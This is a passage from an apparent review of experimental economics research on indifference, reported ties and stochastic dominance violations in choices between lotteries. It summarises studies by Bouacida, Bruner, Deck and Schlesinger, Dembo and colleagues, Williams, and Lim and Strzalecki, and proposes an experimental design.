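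By this measure, 61 of the 138 forced-choice subjects (44%) and 30 of the 135 free-choice subjects (22%) were close to utility maximization and at least as close to it as to two models of incomplete preferences. Only five forced-choice subjects and three free-choice subjects fit a ranking perfectly. The free-choice share is lower partly because deferral counts against utility maximization. When Gerasimou ignored deferrals, 59% of free-choice subjects came close, compared with 51% of forced-choice subjects. In a summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) gives overall shares of about 33% for utility maximization and 22% for incomplete preferences.

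Nearly 80% of the subjects who fit one of the models had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. But 35 of the 50 menus had three or four options, where subjects could select extra bundles for free, so the rankings probably contain too many ties.

The experiment cannot show how many of these people would have looked irrational in an ordinary experiment, where subjects must pick exactly one bundle from each menu. The average forced-choice subject selected more than one bundle in about 24 of the 50 menus. A test that allowed only strict rankings would count all of these multiple selections as errors, but the same person's single picks in an ordinary experiment might have been consistent. Finding out requires a comparison group that can select only one bundle per menu.

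### Paying for extra selections

*Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) included such a group. The 214 subjects chose between four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying text and a memory exercise. They saw all 11 menus of two or more tasks, once without a bonus and once with a bonus for selecting more tasks. The computer then drew one of the selected tasks at random. In the bonus round, selecting k of the n tasks in a menu earned k/n cents, so selecting both tasks in a pair earned 1 cent and selecting one earned half a cent.

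The bonus gives an indifferent person a reason to select everything they like equally well, but it also leads people with a weak preference to select both options. Let the full bonus be ε and suppose someone values x at δ more than y. Compared with selecting x alone, selecting both adds ε/2 to the bonus and lowers the average value of the task by δ/2, so they will select both whenever δ is less than ε. A 1-cent bonus therefore makes any preference worth less than 1 cent look like indifference.

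Making ε smaller reduces this bias, but the bonus must be large enough for people to care about it. Bouacida therefore also uses the choices people make without a bonus. In those choices, people may leave out some of their best options but should not include inferior ones, while the bonus should lead them to include all their best options and perhaps a few that are slightly worse. The true set of best options then lies between the two selections, and if the selections are the same, they are equal to that set.

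Eighteen percent of subjects selected the same tasks with and without a bonus in every menu. Another 40% sometimes selected more tasks with a bonus, but never left out a task they had selected without one. The remaining 42% did leave out such a task, usually in only one or two menus. Neither indifference nor the bonus explains these omissions, since a bonus should only add tasks. People evidently change their selections for other reasons, even when they are free to report ties.

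Subjects chose at least two tasks in 54% of all selections, and only 15% of subjects always selected a single task when there was no bonus. Bouacida also varied how much subjects knew about the tasks. Some read a sentence about each task, some watched a video, and some practised. Subjects who knew more had stricter preferences, but many ties remained even among those who had practised. Some reported ties may therefore disappear as people learn more about the options.

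Allowing ties did not make more subjects satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom held for 57% of the subjects who had to select exactly one task, but for only 40% of those who could select several and received the bonus. But the second group faced a much harder test. With four tasks, there are 20,736 ways to select one from every menu, and 24 of them (one in 864) satisfy the axiom. There are about 26 million ways to select one or more from every menu, and only 75 of them (one in 350,000) satisfy it.

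Using both selections gives a more favourable result. The axiom held for 97% of the subjects whose two selections always matched. For 92% of those whose selections were nested, one can find sets between the two that satisfy it. Together, these subjects make up about 54% of the sample, close to the 57% for single choices. The procedure also makes the axiom easier to satisfy for subjects whose two selections differ a lot, because it allows many sets in between.

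### Adding a small amount to one option

An experimenter can also add a small payment to one option at a time, instead of paying people to select more options. Bouacida traces the idea to Savage (1954) and credits Eric Danan with formalizing it in 2008. The subject chooses between x and y twice, once with the payment added to x and once with it added to y. An indifferent subject takes whichever option has the payment. A subject who prefers one option by more than the payment takes that option both times.

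This test avoids one of the problems with selecting several options, because subjects always get what they choose, so a taste for random draws does not matter. It also provides some evidence about indecision, but that evidence must be interpreted carefully. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the rationality conditions under which this kind of test reveals incomplete preferences.

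The payment has the same bias as Bouacida's bonus, and noise in people's choices makes it hard to keep the payment small. For example, a risk-neutral person who makes logit errors might pick the better of two lotteries 73% of the time when their means differ by 50 pence. If 1 penny is added to every prize in D, this person would choose D over A1 only 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take tens of thousands of choices. Adding 50 pence would have a clear effect, but it would also sway many people who slightly prefer A1. The method also requires two questions for every pair, so the number of questions grows quickly with the number of options.

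### Offering an "indifferent" button

A simpler method is to add a third answer to each pair, meaning that either option will do. Hey and Orme used this format for lotteries in 1994, and Duffy and Smith cite a 2012 experiment by Regenwetter and Davis-Stober that let people express indifference between gambles with known odds. When someone gives this answer, a random device usually picks the option. An indifferent person therefore has no incentive to give it, and someone who wants a random mix of the two options may give it without being indifferent.

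In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, such a button failed to register most of the cases in which people could not tell the options apart. Subjects who did no better than chance with lines one pixel apart pressed it in only 105 of 565 trials with that pair, or 19%. They had a reason to guess instead, because they knew that one line was always longer and paid more. Pressing the button also depended on how subjects felt about the coin toss. Those who were more risk averse pressed it more often, as did those who thought the toss was more favourable.

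The opposite problem appears in price lists, where people choose between a sure payment and a lottery that varies from row to row. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people randomize in any row. Under expected utility, a person should be indifferent in at most one row, but Duffy and Smith report that more than 70% of subjects randomized in two or more. Treating all of these rows as ties would imply that people were indifferent between lotteries of clearly different value. They may instead have wanted a mixture, or been unsure what the lotteries were worth to them.

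### What changes when the options are lotteries

Gerasimou's gift cards and Bouacida's tasks carried no risk. Bouacida warns that the bonus method, as it stands, does not suit risky or ambiguous lotteries, because people may value the random draw as a hedge. Selecting both A1 and B1 amounts to choosing a lottery that pays 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities .175, .45 and .375. An expected-utility maximizer would want this lottery only if A1 and B1 were equally good or the bonus made up the difference. Someone who likes D best, however, may want it because it is close to D. Treating the selection of both as indifference therefore assumes that the person satisfies independence, which is one of the things the experiment is meant to test.

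The bonus can also hide risk aversion. Someone with the utility function √x values A1 at 59 pence more than D, so they will not select both for a bonus of 1 penny. But the person with logarithmic utility and £20,000 of wealth values A1 at only about a fortieth of a penny more than D, so they will select both and appear risk neutral.

There is no reason to expect ties to be as common among lotteries as among gift cards. Many of the gift-card bundles shared a card, since each card appeared in two of the six, and students may not have cared much which of two cafés they went to. A tie between A1 and D is a stronger condition, because for an expected-utility maximizer it implies ties among all the lotteries on the line between A1 and B1.

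On the other hand, false reports are easier to detect with lotteries than with a choice between, say, a bookshop and a restaurant, where nobody can say that a person is wrong to be indifferent. A subject who selects both A1 and A2 violates first-order dominance, and one who reports a tie between A1 and D but not between D and B1 fails the stable-attitudes test.

### A design that would test the rival readings

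Reported ties alone would not show why people change their choices, because the experimenter would not know whether people switch on the same pairs they report as ties. The same people need to face the same lotteries both in repeated forced choices and in choices where they can report a tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou repeated choices over ranked lotteries but allowed only one selection at a time. Gerasimou allowed several selections but showed each menu of gift cards only once. Duffy and Smith came closest, with five forced choices and five choices with an indifference button for each pair, but their participants compared lines rather than lotteries.

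In a lottery version, the experimenter could show subjects {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1} 20 times each in the ordinary format, then ten more times each with the option of selecting both lotteries and having a coin toss determine which one they get. Selecting both would earn an extra 2 pence in five of these ten showings and cost 2 pence in the other five. The experimenter would draw one decision for payment, as before. For {A1, B1}, the predictions would be as follows.

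| Person | Ordinary choices | Selects both for a 2p bonus | Selects both at a 2p cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | May switch | Yes | No |
| Risk averse with utility √x, and slips | Mostly A1 | No, except by mistake | No, except by mistake |
| Likes D best and wants to mix | Switches | Yes | Yes, if the mixture is worth it |
| Undecided | May switch | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Clicks at random | Switches | A third of the time | A third of the time |

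An experimenter can separate indifference from a wish to mix by offering the coin toss once with a 2 pence bonus and once with a 2 pence charge. A risk-neutral person takes the toss with the bonus and avoids it with the charge. A person who wants the mixture may take it even with the charge. The person with square-root utility turns it down both times, because for them replacing A1 with the toss is equivalent to losing 88 pence.

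This design could also distinguish a risk-neutral person who habitually favours the safer lottery from a risk-averse person who sometimes chooses the riskier one by mistake, because only the risk-neutral person would regularly select both for the 2 pence bonus. Someone clicking at random has about a one in 1,850 chance of selecting both in all five showings with the bonus and in none of the five with the cost.

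A person who has given up on comparing the lotteries would also take the 2 pence, so the experiment should also include the pair {A2, B1}. A risk-neutral person would select only B1, which has the higher mean, because selecting both would cost them 50 pence on average. A person who has given up would still select both. The pair {A1, A2} would identify people who do not understand the format. Showing these two pairs five times in each format would bring the total to 110 decisions, ten fewer than Duffy and Smith's subjects made.

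The main comparison would be within each subject. If choices change because of indifference, subjects should switch in the same pairs where they select both lotteries for the bonus but only one when selecting both costs money. If the changes are errors, they should select a single lottery in both cases, usually the one they choose most often in the ordinary format. Half the subjects should begin with the ordinary format and half with the format that allows selecting both, since practice may turn apparent ties into strict preferences.

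Even then, taking the bonus would show only that a person values the two lotteries within about 4 pence of each other, which could mean an exact tie or a slight preference. Some people would also answer differently from one showing to the next, as Duffy and Smith's subjects did with their button, so the analyst would have to decide how often someone must select both before it counts as a tie.

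## What other experiments show about choosing dominant lotteries

Dohmen and Gerasimou built all 15 of their menus from seven lotteries and inferred each subject's attitude to risk from the same choices they tested for consistency. Other experimenters have measured risk aversion separately, used many more lotteries, or let people design their own lottery.

### People known to be risk averse

Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, reports that Levy and Levy (2001) observed violations of second-order dominance and took them as a sign that most people are not risk averse. Bruner objects that Levy and Levy asked hypothetical questions about fairly complicated gambles, did not allow for error, and did not measure risk attitudes separately. Without that separate measure, mistakes can't be distinguished from a preference for risk.

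Bruner gave 106 students 30 decisions and paid them for one drawn at random. Ten of the decisions were between lotteries with equal means. In decision j, one lottery paid $10 with probability j/10 and the other paid $2j with probability one-half, so both had a mean of j dollars. The lottery with the smaller prize is dominant. In decision 6, for example, a 60% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $12. In decision 5, both lotteries are a 50% chance of $10, so only nine decisions test dominance, although Bruner's scores are out of ten.

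In the other 20 decisions, students chose between $5 for certain and each of the same 20 lotteries, arranged in two lists of ten. Bruner classed students as risk averse if they took the $5 at least five times in both lists, and as very risk averse if they took it at least seven times in either list. The paper reports 64 risk-averse students, but its percentages match 66.

| Group | Students | At least 7 dominant choices in 10 | All 10 |
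|---|---|---|---|
| Very risk averse | 26 | 96% | 50% |
| Risk averse | 66 | 76% | 33% |
| Not risk averse in one or both lists | 33 | 58% | 6% |

If either answer to decision 5 counts as correct, someone choosing at random would score at least seven 25% of the time and ten about once in 500 attempts. The risk-averse students did much better than that, but two-thirds of them still took a dominated lottery at least once. If every student had the same error rate, a rate of about 11.5% would give a third of them perfect scores, but nearly 99% would then score seven or more, which is more than actually did. So the errors must have been concentrated in some of the students.

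Some of those students may not have been risk averse at all. A risk-neutral person prefers $5 to the first four lotteries in each list and is indifferent between $5 and the fifth, a 50% chance of $10. If they decide the fifth choice in each list by tossing a coin, they have a 1/4 chance of taking the $5 five times in both lists, which puts them in the risk-averse group. They are also indifferent in all nine dominance decisions.

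The students who took the $5 most often also took the dominant lottery most often. In Bruner's ordered probit and logit models, the predicted chance of a perfect score rises from about 16–21% for a student with five safe choices in the first list to about 68–76% for one with nine. Bruner explains this with Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model, in which people judge the gap between two lotteries relative to the range of utilities on offer. With the utility function x^(1−r), a choice between a chance p_A of the prize R_A and a chance p_B of the larger prize R_B depends on

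[p_A R_A^(1−r) − p_B R_B^(1−r)] / R_B^(1−r).

In decision 6, the ordinary utility gap is about .16 for someone with r = .3 or r = .6. Dividing by the utility of $12 gives .028 for the first person and .058 for the second, so the more risk-averse person should make fewer mistakes. The results fit this model, but they would also make sense if many of the students who made five safe choices were risk neutral.

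### Counting safe choices

Deck and Schlesinger (2013), in *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences*, gave 150 people 38 choices, once each and in random order, and paid them for one of the choices. Seven of the choices were between two lotteries with the same mean, one riskier than the other. In four of the seven, the safer option was a sure amount, such as $7 instead of an even chance of $4 or $10. In the other three, it was a less spread-out gamble, such as an even chance of $40 or $50 instead of an even chance of $20 or $70.

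Subjects could not report indifference, so Deck and Schlesinger inferred it from the number of risky choices each subject made. Under the stricter of their two classifications, a subject who made three or four risky choices out of seven counted as risk neutral.

| Risky choices out of 7 | Label | Subjects | Expected if all 150 tossed coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Risk averse | 105 | 34 |
| 3 or 4 | Risk neutral | 28 | 82 |
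| 5 to 7 | Risk loving | 17 | 34 |

Most subjects were clearly not choosing at random, and 57% made at most one risky choice. The middle label is less reliable. A strictly risk-averse person who errs in 20% of choices has a 14% chance of receiving it, while someone who chooses at random has only a 55% chance. If all 28 people in the middle group were choosing at random, the sample would contain about 51 such people, and the other 23 would have been labelled risk averse or risk loving.

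Mixing safe and risky choices also doesn't violate expected utility here, because the prizes range from $2 to $7 in one task and from $20 to $70 in another. Deck and Schlesinger used the counts to describe people's attitudes and did not require each person to choose the same way every time.

The remaining tasks help test whether the labels are meaningful. In a third-order task, the subject has an even chance of $5 or $10 and must choose which of the two outcomes to add a fair gamble to, such as an even chance of winning or losing $2. People who add it to the $10 are called prudent. In a fourth-order task, the subject must accept two fair gambles and chooses whether to face both in the same outcome or one in each. People who separate them are called temperate. Fifth- and sixth-order tasks combine gambles in more complex ways.

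Deck and Schlesinger expected risk-averse people to combine good outcomes with bad ones in every task, and risk lovers to combine good with good. The two groups should then agree in tasks of odd order and disagree in tasks of even order. The choices followed this pattern. Both groups were mostly prudent (a third-order trait), but they differed significantly in the fourth-order and sixth-order tasks. The people labelled risk loving therefore cannot all have been careless, since random choices in the seven tasks used to label them would not predict their choices in the others.

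Choices became more random as the tasks grew more complicated. In three tasks where one option paid more, over 92% of subjects never took the worse one. In the sixth-order tasks, the difference between their choices and coin tosses was only marginally significant (p = .051), although they spent 31 seconds on each task, compared with 10 seconds for second-order tasks. Exact indifference could produce this result, but only for utility functions of a special form. For example, someone with quadratic utility is indifferent in every task of the third order or above, which does not fit the widespread prudence among subjects. Deck and Schlesinger attribute the randomness to complexity.

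Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, gave pairwise choices of the same general form to a large, demographically representative sample and to undergraduates. In both samples, most people's decisions were consistent with risk aversion, prudence and temperance. The preference for the safer of two lotteries with equal means is therefore not limited to students.

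### Building a lottery from a budget

People can also build their own lottery instead of choosing between ready-made ones. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that each has a security that pays one token if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. A person with a fixed budget chooses how many units of each security to buy. Every point on the budget line is a different lottery, so the person has infinitely many to choose from.

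In *Ever Since Allais* (2025), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues extended this task to three equally likely states. Each of their 168 students from Berkeley and UCLA faced 50 budgets, with new prices each time, and chose a portfolio from each by clicking on a graph. The experimenters paid them for one round drawn at random.

The task distinguishes risk-neutral people from people choosing at random much better than choices between lotteries with equal means do. A risk-neutral person spends the whole budget on the cheapest security, and one student did this almost every time. Another always bought nearly equal amounts of all three, as an extremely risk-averse person would, and a third spent about the same sum on each, which fits a logarithmic utility function. The task is worse at distinguishing risk-neutral people from risk seekers, who also put everything into the cheapest security.

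Dembo and colleagues asked how well each student's choices fit three increasingly strict theories. The weakest requires only an increasing utility function over portfolios. The next also requires the person to respect first-order dominance, and the strictest requires expected utility, without assuming risk aversion. All three allow ties, since the chosen portfolio only has to be at least as good as every other affordable one. They rule out indifference among all portfolios, which would fit any set of choices, because more tokens must be better.

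Few people fit any theory perfectly over 50 choices, so Dembo and colleagues measured how far each person departed from a theory, as a share of the budget. They compared each choice only with portfolios costing at most a fraction e of the budget. A person's score is the largest e at which the theory fits all their choices, and a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, uses an example to show how dominance affects such a score. The two states are equally likely, the securities cost .4 and .6, and the budget is 12. Someone buys 7.5 units of the cheap security and 15 of the expensive one. Buying 15 of the cheap one and 7.5 of the expensive one gives the same lottery for 10.5. The remaining 1.5 would buy another 2.5 units of the expensive security, for a total of 15 and 10, which first-order dominates the original choice. The person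 has wasted 12.5% of the budget, so their score for respecting dominance is at most .875. Yet this single choice perfectly fits some increasing utility function, such as one that puts more weight on the second state.

| Theory | Perfect fit | Score above .95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing utility | 16.1% | 63.1% | .968 |
| Also respects first-order dominance | 0% | 28.0% | .898 |
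| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% | .874 |

For 143 of the 168 students, the drop from a perfect score to the dominance score was larger than the further drop to the expected-utility score, which also requires independence. For 65 students, there was no further drop. Theories that weaken independence but keep first-order dominance, such as rank-dependent utility, therefore cannot explain much of what these students did.

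Theories with intransitive preferences do not explain these choices either. All 141 students whose choices did not fit an increasing utility function made at least one direct reversal. They bought one portfolio when they could afford a second, and bought the second when they could afford the first, and in one of those cases the portfolio they passed over was cheaper. No complete preference over the two portfolios is consistent with this, even if it is intransitive elsewhere.

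One very bad choice can lower the scores. An expected-utility maximizer who misclicks once in 50 rounds may get the same low score for dominance and for expected utility, and so look like one of the 65 students with no further drop. Dembo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by recalculating the scores for 1,000 random halves of each student's choices. For 142 students, the departure from dominance remained significantly larger than the further drop.

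They also simulated people who respected dominance to the same degree as the students but otherwise chose at random. Among those with dominance scores above .95, the departure from dominance exceeded the further drop for 65.5% of the students but only 4.2% of the simulated people. The students thus came closer to expected utility than they would have by merely avoiding dominated portfolios.

In similar experiments with two equally likely states, Dembo and colleagues found the same result for 850 of 956 subjects. But two states give a weak test of independence. More than 80% of simulated people who respected dominance but otherwise chose at random scored above .9 for expected utility, compared with just over 20% with three states. In a group of 46 people who faced two states with unequal odds, departures from independence were about as large as the others.

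### Why first-order violations are common on budget lines

In the Dohmen–Gerasimou experiment, at most 21 of 308 subjects chose a first-order dominated lottery in any round, and 97% of Bruner's students passed a similar check. But none of the 168 students in Dembo and colleagues' experiment respected first-order dominance in all 50 rounds.

Part of the explanation is that the better lottery is harder to notice on a budget line than in a small menu. The menu shows A1 and A2 side by side, and one has an obviously lower chance of paying nothing. Someone choosing a point on a budget line has to notice that swapping the two amounts would give the same lottery for less money.

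Many violations also come from people who want nearly equal amounts of each security. With two equally likely states, every portfolio with less of the cheaper security than of the more expensive one is dominated. A very cautious person aims for equal amounts, which is where the dominated part of the budget line begins. If their click misses slightly in a random direction, they violate dominance half the time. With three equally likely states, the amounts can fall in six orders, and only the order with the most of the cheapest security and the least of the most expensive is undominated. The same person would then violate dominance in five rounds out of six, while losing almost nothing.

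Williams compared the same people's choices in several tasks, using data that Friedman, Habib, James and Williams published in 2022. The analysis covers 140 students at UC Santa Cruz, who each completed 56 trials. In some trials they chose from a budget line, and in others they used sliders to spend a "jar" of cash on two securities. They also filled in price lists with six rows. Each row offers a safer and a riskier lottery, and the odds of the larger prize improve from row to row. Anyone who switches to the riskier lottery and later switches back has made a dominated combination of choices.

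| Task | Opportunities | Violations | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 263 (13%) | 761 (39%) |
| Jar, all cash must be spent | 1,247 | 135 (11%) | 484 (39%) |
| Jar, cash may be kept | 1,278 | 131 (10%) | 497 (39%) |
| Price list in words | 280 | 23 (8%) | 253 (90%) |
| Price list drawn as dots on lines | 140 | 21 (15%) | 126 (90%) |

A price list's six choices together count as one opportunity, so its rates are not directly comparable with those for the other tasks. Subjects did far better than random choice in every task. No one made more than 16 violations, out of at most 38 opportunities, and 14% of people made none.

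To measure how serious each violation was, Williams multiplied ln(x/y) by L, where x and y are the amounts of the two securities and

L = ln(π_x/π_y) − ln(p_x/p_y).

Here π is the probability of a state and p the price of its security. Where a violation is possible, the product is negative if the person bought less of the security that is cheaper or more likely to pay. Williams called a violation major if the product was −1 or lower, and only 17 of the 263 violations on budget lines were major. This standard is lenient, since wasting 12.5% of the budget in the example above gives a product of only −.28. Between 36 and 49 violations were at least that serious. But even with a cutoff of −.05, only 92 would be major, so most people who violated dominance were very close to buying equal amounts.

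These results are compatible with the much larger losses that Dembo and colleagues measured. Williams counts every violation, most of which are small, while Dembo and colleagues' scores depend mainly on a person's worst choices out of 50.

The small size of the violations also suggests that imprecise clicking caused many of them. Williams compared the subjects with simulated people whose risk aversion varied at random from one decision to the next. On budget lines, the simulated people made fewer violations than the subjects (141 on average) but more major ones (50).

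When someone makes a single choice from a budget line with equal odds, a test of second-order dominance detects no mistakes that a test of first-order dominance would miss. If the chosen portfolio holds the most of the cheapest security and the least of the most expensive, some increasing, concave utility function makes it a best choice. Otherwise, the portfolio is first-order dominated, and choosing it is a mistake for everyone who likes money, whether or not they are risk-averse.

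### Lottery pairs drawn at random

Some researchers draw lottery pairs at random, so that they cannot pick questions that favour a particular theory. Lim and Strzalecki prove that researchers cannot test expected utility this way unless they assume something about the shape of the utility function. When the prizes come from a continuous distribution, any set of answers fits expected utility with probability one, however many questions people answer.

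When lotteries are drawn at random and no prize appears twice, any set of choices is consistent with expected utility. Assigning a utility of 1 to every prize in the chosen lotteries and 0 to every prize in the rejected ones gives those lotteries expected utilities of 1 and 0, so every choice is strictly best. Even a person who takes 3.17 for certain over 8.42 for certain passes, because expected utility alone does not require people to prefer more money. Hand-built menus avoid the problem by reusing a few prizes, so that each choice limits which other choices are consistent with expected utility. The Allais paradox depends on this repetition, so random lotteries without it cannot reveal the paradox. Dembo and colleagues also drew their budgets at random, but they required utility to increase with money, and each choice rejected a range of portfolios.

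Requiring utility to increase with the prize makes the choices testable again because it ranks different prizes. Suppose a subject takes 10 for certain over an even chance of 4 or 20, and then takes an even chance of 3 or 19 over 11 for certain. Neither choice is first-order dominated, and the two questions have no prize in common. But an increasing utility function ranks 11 above 10, and an even chance of 4 or 20 above an even chance of 3 or 19. Since the subject chose 10 over the even chance of 4 or 20, by transitivity they should have taken the 11.

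Requiring utility to be concave as well makes the test stricter still. A single choice can now fail it, such as taking an even chance of 2 or 15 over 9 for certain. Choices from several pairs can also fail it jointly by violating the cancellation condition for increasing, concave utility.

Lim and Strzalecki applied these tests to the repeated choices in choices13k. They removed questions with hidden probabilities, correlated payoffs, feedback or two-stage lotteries. That left 4,741 subjects with at least two questions, and two-thirds of them had exactly two. They treated every choice as a strict preference. To handle changed answers, one analysis kept only the questions that a subject had answered the same way all five times, which left 2,183 subjects with at least two questions. The other used each subject's majority choice on each question.

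The table shows how many people violated each theory, out of those whose questions made a violation possible.

| Theory | Same answer all five times | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| With increasing utility | 92 of 1,024 (9%) | 414 of 2,035 (20%) |
| With increasing, concave utility | 616 of 2,008 (31%) | 1,791 of 4,335 (41%) |

Indifference explains few of these violations. When lotteries are drawn at random, a given person almost never values two of them exactly equally, apart from coincidences due to rounding. A risk-neutral person who chooses carefully passes both tests, because the means nearly always differ and a straight-line utility function counts as concave.

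Occasional slips also probably don't explain the choices of the 616 people in the first column, who gave the same answer all five times to every question that counted. Some may have repeated their first answer without thinking. At most 92 of the 616 violated expected utility with an increasing utility function, so at least 524 made choices that fit some increasing utility function, though not a concave one. These people may have maximized expected utility but liked risk over some range of prizes.

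The higher rates under majority choice are harder to interpret because Lim and Strzalecki do not report how often random answers would produce a violation. Their results for pairs of questions answered by the same person allow a rough comparison. If a violation is possible, at least one of the four combinations of answers to a pair must be one, so someone answering by coin toss would produce a violation at least 25% of the time.

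| Pairs of questions in which a violation is possible | Same answer all five times | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| With increasing utility | 121 of 1,492 (8%) | 673 of 3,358 (20%) |
| With increasing, concave utility | 838 of 3,102 (27%) | 2,902 of 7,817 (37%) |

On the test of increasing utility, people who answered consistently did much better than chance, while the majority choices may have beaten chance by only five percentage points. For increasing, concave utility, as many as three of the four combinations of answers can be violations, so a person tossing coins could fail between 25% and 75% of the time. Judging whether 27% and 37% are good or bad results would require counting the combinations that each pair of questions rules out.
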